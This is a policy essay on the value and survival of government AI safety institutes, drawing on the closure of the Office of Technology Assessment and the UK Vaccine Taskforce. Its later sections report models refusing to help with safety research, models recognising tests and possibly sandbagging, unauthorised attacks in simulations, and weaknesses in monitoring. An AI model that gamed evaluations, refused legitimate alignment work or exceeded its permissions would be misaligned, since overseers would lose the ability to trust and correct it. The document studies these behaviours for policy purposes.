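- **Duplication.** Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, said OTA had done a good job but that other agencies could do the same work.
- **Slowness.** A report could take 18 months or more, so some came out after Congress had already decided.
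- **Bias.** Some Republicans thought OTA had set out to discredit Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. Rush Holt, a former congressman, replied years later that the shield clearly wouldn't have worked as claimed.

Critics had made some of these complaints since the 1970s, so the complaints don't explain why OTA closed in 1995. The American Institute of Physics (1995) reported that the new Republican majority wanted a smaller government and that Senate leaders hoped to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget. Closing OTA would save about a tenth of that amount.

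Congress only narrowly decided to close OTA. The House voted to move its work to the Congressional Research Service with $15 million, and a Senate attempt to save the office failed 54 to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close it, as the American Institute of Physics' *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995) reported, and no other agency inherited the team. OTA's director and several analysts had already taken jobs in Bill Clinton's administration. The Computing Research Association thought this had strengthened Republican suspicions that OTA was a Democratic institution.

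Congress at first asked the National Academies, which are independent scientific bodies, for more advice, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. In 2002 its auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) completed a trial assessment of the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. GAO published only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had produced about 750 publications in just over two decades. The comparison exaggerates the drop because OTA's total includes background papers and workshop records.

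GAO finally set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, and it grew from 49 staff to 116 by 2021 (GAO, 2022). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* praised this progress but argued that GAO's risk-averse culture and the team's lack of separate legal authorities still held it back.

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount again, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

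### The Vaccine Taskforce

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, which the government presented in 2023 as a model for its AI team, lasted a much shorter time. Its members came from industry, universities and government, and Kate Bingham led it from May to December 2020. Many people credit her with making Britain the first country to start vaccinating its citizens against Covid.

Bingham and her deputy, Clive Dix, wanted the government to keep this capacity after the pandemic. Their December 2020 report called for a permanent system to develop, make and supply vaccines quickly, according to Wise (2024) in the *BMJ*. The government didn't publish the report, but a committee of MPs did more than three years later, after Dix gave them a copy.

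In January 2024 Dix, who had succeeded Bingham as head of the taskforce, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that everything that had made the taskforce work was "literally gone" (*Emerging diseases and learnings from covid-19*, 2024). His main example was Valneva, a company whose vaccine used a whole inactivated virus. The taskforce had helped it build capacity for 200 million doses in case newer methods failed. The government then cancelled the contract before the final trial had produced results, and Valneva had to close the site. Dix said other manufacturers had left Britain because the government had treated them badly, and that this had made the country less resilient.

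In The Independent's *Former vaccine tsar accuses government of failing to prepare for future pandemics*, Bingham similarly accused the government of "dismantling" her systems and said Britain had fallen behind the European Union.

Both were judging their successors, so their criticism may be harsher than an outsider's. The Covid-19 Inquiry's chair, who praised the taskforce's work, described it as one of several temporary taskforces, and closing an emergency body after the emergency is not necessarily a mistake. But the government also failed to create the permanent vaccines agency that the taskforce's leaders had recommended.

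Dix said ministers relied instead on a ten-year deal with the vaccine maker Moderna. The government also has a vaccine testing centre at Porton Down. Dix thought its scientists were very good at analysis but that nobody there understood the vaccine industry or could lead a national strategy. In March 2025 the government replied to a House of Lords committee's concerns about vaccine capacity. In October 2026 it published its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 4 report, which sets out how it has acted on the five recommendations on vaccines and treatments, and where it will do more.

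Andrew Pollard, who led the trials of the Oxford vaccine, was more optimistic about clinical research. He told the same committee that much of the trial network had survived because hospitals use it for other research between pandemics. The government had therefore kept much of its ability to test vaccines but lost the people who could negotiate with manufacturers and advise ministers. An AI institute could decline in the same way, keeping its skilled testers but losing the people whom companies and ministers listen to.

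### Why some bodies survive

Statutory footing, meaning that a law sets out a body's existence or duties, did not save OTA, while AISI and the US centre have lasted this long without it. Obernolte's bill would leave the US centre with a weakness similar to OTA's because it wouldn't guarantee any money. A law that requires a particular result may protect the work better. Pollard said Britain's medicines regulator had fallen badly behind in approving trials in 2023 but was meeting its legally binding deadlines again from September. But the regulator still had its duties and budget, so recovering was much easier than reopening a closed office.

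**Cross-party support** didn't save OTA either. Its board had equal numbers from each party, and its Republican chairman, Amo Houghton, fought to keep it open. The Computing Research Association suggested that analysis which favours no special interest "makes no political friends". Support from a few well-informed members is not enough when their leaders want to cut spending. In Britain, prime ministers from both main parties have supported AISI, which is probably worth more.

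**Usefulness to the new government's aims** fits all five cases. The US centre began comparing American models with Chinese ones, the national laboratories joined Trump's drive to speed up science, and AISI emphasised security. Dix complained that once a couple of vaccines worked, the government no longer cared about the rest, while Packard said OTA had "outgrown its usefulness". But it's easy to call a body useful after it has survived, and a body may stay useful only by giving up the work an earlier government created it to do.

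**Closeness to the security services** also separates the three bodies that still exist from the two that closed, so we can't tell from these cases which of the two explanations matters more. Those ties probably helped AISI, but a powerful partner can take over a small body's work, as the NSA may be doing with the US centre's hacking tests.

Tools that others depend on are better at preserving knowledge than at keeping an institution open. Inspect could outlast AISI, and Holt said in 2006 that many of OTA's reports were still useful, more than a decade after Congress closed the office. None of these cases shows a government keeping an institution open because outsiders used its tools.

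Five cases are far too few to settle the question. Suppose an explanation has nothing to do with survival and fits each case only by chance, as if someone had tossed a coin. It would fit all five cases one time in 32. With five independent explanations to try, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

$$1 - \left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^5 \approx 0.15,$$

or roughly one in seven. The real chance of being misled is higher, because deciding whether a body was "useful" or "close" to the security services leaves plenty of room for judgement.

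The institutions have also faced different levels of political opposition. Democrats had dominated Congress for most of OTA's life, so its 20-odd years of survival revealed little about how it would fare under a Republican majority that wanted to cut spending. The US centre has already survived a hostile change of government. AISI may be the stronger institution, but it is only three years old, and every prime minister it has served has wanted to keep it and none has tried to silence it.

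### Going back to earlier work

A body that has changed direction can resume its earlier work quickly if it still has the right people. CAISI published an assessment about six weeks after the June 2026 halt because its testers were still there and mainly needed permission. GAO's science team more than doubled in about two years once Congress asked for it, but Congress took more than two decades to ask.

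Without those people, returning to work on discrimination or privacy would take longer. AISI needed about eight months from its chair's appointment to hire its first 23 researchers and begin testing models before release, even with a prime minister who badly wanted it to succeed. The US centre would probably need at least that long to rebuild such a team. The job notice covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and competition with foreign AI, which require different expertise.

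The US centre should find it easier to resume work on loss of control. Christiano leads its safety work, and its staff already know how to test agents and look for hidden behaviour in models. But they may leave before an administration wants that work, and the centre would then have the software but few people able to judge the results.

An institute's current team could test for a return on the investment by repeating an old evaluation. The US centre, for example, could rerun its 2024 hacking tests on o1, if OpenAI still makes the model available, and see whether it gets similar scores. This would show whether the team could still do the old work, though not whether it could test today's models. A new mission statement would be poor evidence of a return, because the institutes' names and stated aims have changed much faster than their work.

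The centre would also have to publish a full assessment of a new American model, including any results the developer disliked. It should report how many people work on loss of control and what access they have to models before release. Records of officials' plans before and after they saw the centre's results would show whether it had regained influence. Freedom to publish probably has to return first, because without it outsiders can't check whether the other four have returned.

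## What the capacity is worth if alignment proves easy

If alignment proves easy, the remaining dangers would come from people who intend harm and people who use AI systems carelessly. Security work would then matter most, and it has also survived changes of government better than most of what the institutes do.

### The dangers that obedient AI leaves

An obedient AI system will help a terrorist as readily as an engineer if it can't distinguish between them. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and that their uses of AI included designing explosive devices. AI developers forbid such uses, but a model often can't verify who is asking or why.

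People can also give an obedient system work it isn't fit for. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) examined more than 1,000 tools that connect AI agents to financial services and found that new tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions instead of only analysing data. An agent that misreads an invoice can lose a customer's money even though it is trying to do what the customer wants.

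Foreign models raise another problem, because a model can do what its developer wants and still be unsafe for its users. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

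Concentration of power is the danger that grows most directly as AI systems become more obedient. A dictator relies on soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order, and a dishonest company relies on employees, who might report its conduct. Replacing these people with AI systems that always obeyed would remove that check.

### Persuasion

In its earlier experiments, AISI measured people's political views before and after they talked to AI models. Larger models changed people's minds more, and small models trained to persuade could rival much larger ones. But people who used a chatbot to research political issues learned about as much as people who searched the internet. The danger therefore seems to depend on whether someone has told the model to persuade.

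*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or to AI. A comparison group discussed a non-political topic with an AI model.

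| Persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Even so, no debater's estimated effect was larger than AI's average effect.

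AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. But the limit changed speed and length together, so it can't show that the number of claims caused AI's advantage.

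In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. One conversation long before an election would probably matter little, but nobody yet knows what repeated conversations would do.

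A government could use these results to write election rules. Labels on AI messages may not protect voters much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labels don't make the messages less persuasive. Limiting the length and speed of automated replies would address the apparent source of AI's persuasive advantage, but the limits would be hard to enforce. A rule that covered only the largest AI companies would miss small models trained to persuade.

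### Biology

AISI also tested whether AI helps people without scientific training to plan difficult laboratory work. One group used frontier models to write step-by-step instructions for recovering a virus, while the other used only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

What this means in practice depends on how many people succeed without AI. If that share is $q$, the share who succeed with AI is

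$$\frac{4.7\,q}{1 - q + 4.7\,q}.$$

If 10% succeed without AI, about 34% succeed with it. If only 1% do, AI raises the figure to less than 5%.

A novice with a feasible plan may also fail to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on tasks in a real laboratory. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. That is about four people against five, which is too few to rule out a substantial benefit or harm. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 individual steps.

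*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. Together, these results suggest that the AI of 2025 helped much more with planning than with handling materials. AISI reported that novices in its own laboratory studies did better the more they used AI, but the keenest novices may have used AI more and also worked harder at everything else. Today's models are much more capable than those in the trial.

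Ministers have to decide how to divide money between safeguards inside AI models and controls outside them, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. If practical skill remains the main obstacle, controls on materials and equipment keep most of their value. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026 the British government promised £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments, which would also help against natural diseases. It isn't publicly known whether AISI's findings influenced the decision to fund the lab.

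### Open-weight models

Safeguards inside a model help only while its developer controls it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older.

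AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This slightly understates the gap for V4-Pro. On the simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model for hacking, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models on long attacks.

V4-Pro was much cheaper, however. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts wouldn't help if V4-Pro always got stuck at the same step.

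The NCSC can treat the gap as a rough deadline. Once the best closed models can exploit a weakness, hospitals and banks may have only a few months to fix it before anyone can download a model with similar abilities, so a two-year upgrade programme would be much too slow. They may have even less time than that. The Straits Times reported that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October 2026 to protect them after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

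### Public expertise without a fear of losing control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour public expertise in AI even though they doubt that AI will escape human control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, while people keep control of important decisions.

They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers thought had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

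"AI as Normal Technology" argues that misuse is a bigger concern than misalignment, but that developers can't train it away. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whoever wrote the email. The paper therefore recommends that governments invest in resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it.

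Narayanan and Kapoor list more technical expertise in government among the policies that would help even if their view of AI is wrong. They don't say the same about promoting open-weight models, which could make a superintelligent system harder to control. This is close to claiming that institutes have positive value however hard alignment is. But they would not defend that claim by weighting the value in each scenario by its probability, because they think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. They also want most defences close to where attacks happen, so they might prefer to put many of the experts in hospitals and power companies rather than in an institute.

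Part of their confidence rests on companies proving that a system is reliable in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. The accidents of summer 2026 count against this, because AI agents attacked real organisations while developers and AISI were still testing the agents. The accidents make misalignment harder to dismiss, without weakening the case for government expertise.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the view that AI is a normal technology but suggests that the policy conclusions drawn from that view may be correct. It argues that the West must keep strengthening its defences and stay in control of the technology as its adversaries advance. People with such different reasons could vote for the same institute and then disagree about what it should do.

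### Could existing agencies do the work?

If alignment is easy, most of the harm from AI will fall in areas that governments already oversee. Britain has the NCSC for hacking, health agencies for disease, and regulators for elections and consumer products. A sceptic could reasonably propose giving these bodies AISI's money.

These agencies understand the harms, but fewer of their staff know how to get the best performance from a model, break its safeguards or spot a faulty test. Those skills apply to both biology and hacking, so one team can serve several agencies that would otherwise compete for the same experts. For example, the NCSC could review the defences in AISI's hardest cyber range without having to build the range.

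A shared team can also negotiate access once for everyone. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Indian Express.

This reply has several weaknesses. Anthropic might have given the NCSC access even if AISI had not existed, and it built its nuclear classifier directly with the NNSA. Open-weight models need no special access. Agencies can also commission research, as AISI did with RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges. The NCSC could have commissioned the same trial, though it would still have needed someone able to judge the work.

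The government's decisions also cast some doubt on the idea of one shared team. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit that recruits technical experts much as AISI does, with up to £200 million of support from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in computing and access to models. AISI will still be better placed to test what models can do for an attacker. But the lab also aims to prevent AI-assisted weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, so the two bodies could duplicate some work and compete for staff.

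AISI probably contributes least to consumer protection, where it has left work on bias to others and regulators often know more than it does about how people use a product. If alignment is easy, a smaller shared team that tests new models and trains other agencies might provide most of the benefit.

### Could the state misuse its expertise?

Institute staff know how to remove a model's safeguards and how to measure whether a message changes people's minds. A government could use those skills to monitor its critics, favour friendly companies or make models give politically convenient answers. Closing the institutes could make some abuses harder, but it would not remove the danger, because intelligence agencies can hire their own experts and ministers can pressure companies without any expertise.

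Favouritism is the easiest of these to guard against. If an institute runs the same tests on every company's models and publishes the results, outsiders can repeat the tests and notice special treatment. This safeguard is weak in the United States as long as the White House restricts the American centre's reports and the NSA keeps its benchmark secret.

Political control of models' answers is harder to detect, because an official can pressure a company in private. CAISI has already tested whether Chinese models repeated their government's narratives. A future administration could run a similar test on American models and call the answers it disliked a security flaw. Parliament or Congress could forbid an institute from judging the political content of domestic models' answers, and require officials to publish any request to change those answers. In Britain, Kyle gave an assurance as a minister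 that AISI's work did not centre on freedom of speech, but it did not have the force of law.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls for stronger justification when a government acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The order that made Anthropic cut off its foreign users in June 2026 appears to meet all three conditions. Testing a model with its developer's consent restricts nobody, which is a good reason to keep testing separate from decisions about who may use it.

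Publication does little to prevent surveillance, because the government would keep its use of AI secret. Agreements with developers could limit an institute's use of models without safeguards to testing, and an outside auditor could check the records. Courts and parliamentary committees would still have to oversee the intelligence agencies, with technical advice from people who don't work for the government.

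AISI's persuasion research may need the closest supervision. AISI doesn't share most of the transcripts with third parties, because they often contain personal data and because anyone who knew how much each conversation had changed someone's mind could use them to train more persuasive models. But AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, close to a prime minister who has an interest in winning elections. An Oxford ethics committee approved the experiments, but its approval doesn't guarantee that the data will never be used politically. A stronger rule would also stop AISI from sharing those transcripts with the rest of the government.

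## What the capacity is worth if alignment is moderately hard or very hard

If alignment isn't easy, governments also have to worry about AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended. If it is moderately hard, government experts can help researchers and companies solve the problem in time. If it is so hard that nobody will solve it in time, the same experts are useful mainly for recognising this, convincing ministers and checking that developers slow down.

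### Buying time for research

A flaw usually does least damage when testers find it in a model too weak to exploit it. Souly and colleagues looked for this kind of flaw by testing whether four models would sabotage safety research. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, how independently the model worked and whether the research would change the model itself. They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few possible attempts, but people checked some of these and judged all the ones they checked to be false alarms.

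AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, such as work on reducing models' tendency to preserve themselves. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help with some of AISI's own work. If companies come to depend on AI for alignment research, a model that refuses to help study how to limit models' autonomy could be a serious obstacle. AISI found the problem in Opus 4.5 while Anthropic could still change the model.

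Testers can also strengthen the safeguards around a model, as METR and Redwood did when they found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. If alignment is moderately hard, good monitoring might keep an imperfectly aligned model in check long enough for researchers to fix it.

Some problems take longer to fix than a company wants to wait, so a government may need grounds to require a delay. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after American officials decided that its abilities resembled those of the restricted Anthropic models. It isn't clear whose tests the officials relied on, but they could hardly have made the comparison without technical advice. Companies also sometimes delay by choice. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would postpone the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's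 Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

The value of a delay depends on how close researchers are to a solution. Suppose they have a 3% chance each month of finding an adequate method. Then a six-month delay gives them a chance of

$$1 - 0.97^6 \approx 0.17$$

of finding one during the extra time. If alignment is so hard that the monthly chance is 0.1%, six months gives them a chance of only 0.6%, and thirty years gives them about 30%. The rates are made up, but they show why someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard might ask for months while someone who thinks it is very hard might ask for decades.

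### What a passed test leaves open

A test shows what a model does under the conditions the testers chose. A model that breaks into a simulated network clearly can do so, but if it fails, it may lack the skill, the testers may have set it up badly, or it may have held back on purpose. In tests of alignment, bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, since a model could behave well either because it has the intended aims or because it expects someone to be watching.

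A signatory of the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development who works on safety at Google DeepMind wrote that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* makes a similar assumption about every level above 3.

The problem gets worse if models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with two AISI researchers, tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. If we picked one record of each kind at random, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families compared, the newest model did best.

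Most of the test records behind these figures were chats, many of them short exam-style questions, which are probably easier to recognise than a realistic simulation. Li and colleagues also measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act differently because of it. A model could even hide this ability by deliberately answering wrongly.

Models could barely tell AISI's simulations of ordinary coding from real work, but they still found its sabotage tests suspicious because the situations were unusually sensitive. More realistic simulations may not fix this, since a model rarely gets a chance to sabotage important research in everyday use. Souly and colleagues argue that a model given such work for real would probably have the same suspicions, in which case the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

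AISI also counted how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and the early version of Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low figure is only mildly reassuring.

Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour seems to depend on the model. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites later work on open-weight models in which adding or removing such reasoning had little or no effect. A clean result may therefore be due to the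 model recognising the test, but testers can't assume that it always is.

An institute could therefore publish each test's result with a measure of how recognisable the test is, as Li and colleagues recommend. Their software works with Inspect, so AISI and the other institutes that use Inspect could start fairly easily.

### Is it too early to audit?

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for meaningful audits. An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted way to check it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A company may report good scores on alignment tests only because it trained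 its models to do well on them.

She wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence before anyone tries to certify it. They would form hypotheses about how a company could lose control of its models, look for ways to test those hypotheses, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, and scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the debate. Outsiders could also tell a thorough investigator from one who is lenient with the company.

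Cotra is writing about independent groups, but her argument leaves state experts plenty to do. They can compare several companies, pay for investigations that no company would choose, and publish results that a private evaluator might have to withhold. But her argument counts against a secret benchmark like the NSA's and any institute that gives ministers a simple verdict of safe or unsafe. By her standard, AISI's public account of its own accident was a good start, while the White House's restrictions on CAISSI remove much of the reason for having a public investigator.

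Some checks, though, don't need a mature science. An inspector can find out whether a company ran the monitoring it promised, or told the government about an accident, without knowing how to measure a model's aims. These checks would catch negligence, and Cotra counts checking companies' compliance among the valuable jobs for outsiders. But a company could pass all of them and still build a system that nobody can control.

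### What the July letter asks governments to build

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They were worried that AI would soon automate AI research and that capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to control them. No company or country wants to slow down alone. In the full text, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees ask the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing down. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

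The letter doesn't specify those tools. In August IFP answered it with 23 recommendations. One was that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement, and another was that countries with national AI institutes jointly build the technical capacity to do so. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, each measure should cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates research. This resembles the case for investments that are worthwhile however hard alignment is, although IFP is hedging against uncertainty about whether AI will automate research.

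Checking a slowdown is in one way easier than checking alignment, because inspectors can count computer chips without understanding what a model wants. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in California, describes how such a system could work. Governments would:

- move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres
- track new chips from the few factories that make them
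- use monitoring equipment to detect forbidden training
- interview researchers about their work.

He also suggests placing permanent inspectors at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at the companies it regulates. If rival states didn't trust the monitoring equipment, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm they were off, but everyone would then lose the use of existing AI models too.

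The hardest part is finding computers that nobody has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that this will be the first part of enforcement to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Inspectors can find a huge data centre, but they may not find a single rack of machines. Better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed, and Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today. At the slowest of those rates, after five years it would need

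$$\frac{100{,}000}{3^5} \approx 410$$

chips for the same length of training. At the fastest rate it would need fewer than 30 after only two years. A long pause therefore has to restrict research as well as chips, and it is much harder to verify that nobody is having useful ideas.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines whether an agreement between the United States and China to pause in 2035 and restart in 2040 would last that long. Government experts could help answer this by estimating how quickly the limits need to tighten. Early spending could also make an agreement more likely. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that research now can reduce the cost of later checks and the security worries they raise.

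The existing institutes would need different staff for much of this work. Someone who is good at breaking a model's safeguards may know little about tamper-proof chips or inspecting a military site. The American national laboratories have secure facilities and long experience of weapons work, so they may be a better place to find some of these skills. AISI's testers would still help decide which abilities are dangerous enough to set off a slowdown.

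### If only a halt is enough

MIRI thinks governments need to go further than the letter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting work that makes the most advanced AI more capable, but letting people keep using current systems. The United States and China would lead the agreement and verify each other's compliance. MIRI says in its summary that the halt could last decades because the science of alignment is so immature.

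Barnett argues for acting early mainly because nobody knows where the point of no return is. In Barnett's view, researchers can't predict a model's abilities before training it, or measure whether it could start a runaway process of AI improving AI. A government that waits for a clear warning may get one only after it can no longer stop the process.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, criticised the letter for talking about "security measures" and "oversight", which he thinks make the problem look manageable by ordinary means. He compared AI to a bridge that some engineers give a 2% to 20% chance of collapse and others give over 90%, and said people would close such a bridge immediately. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty of halting AI, which is persuading rivals to halt too. A halt could also postpone medical advances for decades, and Barnett accepts that enforcing it might in extreme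 cases require military force. These consequences are bearable if the alternative is probably extinction, but very hard to justify if a few more years of research would solve alignment.

The disagreement depends largely on whether researchers can learn enough about much stronger models by experimenting with today's. If they can, a series of short delays and careful tests might be enough. But if abilities jump too suddenly, as Martin assumes they do above level 7, the experiments will be misleading when people need them most.

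A halt would give state experts more work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a possible technical body, staffed by the signatory countries, whose inspectors would monitor research as well as computing. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called for Britain to ban the pursuit of superintelligence and suggested AISI as the regulator. AISI would then need legal powers. Experts would also have to judge when it was safe to restart, which brings back the scientific problem that Cotra describes.

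Before any of this, somebody has to convince ministers that no known method is adequate. AISI's directors came close in their November 2026 letter to Burnham. The security services were also receptive. According to the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, had said a year earlier that people would expect AISI to be thinking about AI systems that evade human control. But persuading Burnham isn't enough, because most frontier models come from American companies and Trump has rejected international guardrails. If alignment is very hard, AISI's value therefore depends heavily on whether officials in Washington and Beijing believe it.

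### How the experts could make things worse

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. When journalists asked the government about the danger, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release "only last week", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. That was true, but it didn't mean Astra had passed. Less than three weeks later AISI reported that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

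A clean result can mislead ministers in the same way. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model has dangerous aims, and that a test never raises false alarms. If the test catches a dangerous model with probability $d$, then after a clean result the chance that the model is dangerous is

$$\frac{0.2(1-d)}{0.2(1-d) + 0.8}.$$

If $d$ is 90%, this comes to about 2%. If $d$ is only 10%, because the model usually recognises the test, it is still about 18%. A minister who believes the first figure when the second is correct underestimates the danger more than sevenfold, and may approve a release that he would have stopped without the test.

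The best reply is that ministers would get reassurance anyway, from companies with a product to sell. An honest institute can tell them how weak its tests are, and AISI has done this in public. Researchers could measure how much reassurance the tests deserve by giving AISI a mixture of ordinary models and models secretly trained to have hidden aims, then counting what share of the second group it caught. Planted aims may be easier to find than accidental ones, so that share would probably be an upper limit on $d$. If it was low and ministers still cited clean tests when they approved releases, the institute would probably be doing harm.

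State experts could also lend official approval to a race. The American centre's estimates of the lead over China could discourage a slowdown, and a government's seal of approval could make each new model look like a responsible step. Voluntary testing can add to the pressure to race by slowing only the companies that agree to it. Supporters can reply that companies and governments were racing before the institutes existed, and that Barnett thinks the equipment for steering AI development is largely the same as the equipment for halting it. The records of officials' plans that would reveal an institute's influence would also help to settle this, by showing whether the experts' measurements led to limits or verification talks, or whether officials mostly used them to justify speeding up.

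The third danger is that governments take experts away from more useful work. This would do the most harm if alignment is moderately hard, because moving a good researcher into an office that writes briefings could delay a solution. Competition for these people begins early. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI among the destinations of people from its training programmes. But the supply can grow, and GovAI trained a record 74 people in three-month fellowships that year. Institutes could ask new staff what other job they would have taken, then check a year later whether their old employers had replaced them. If most had left alignment research and nobody had filled their places, a government would do better to fund those teams directly.
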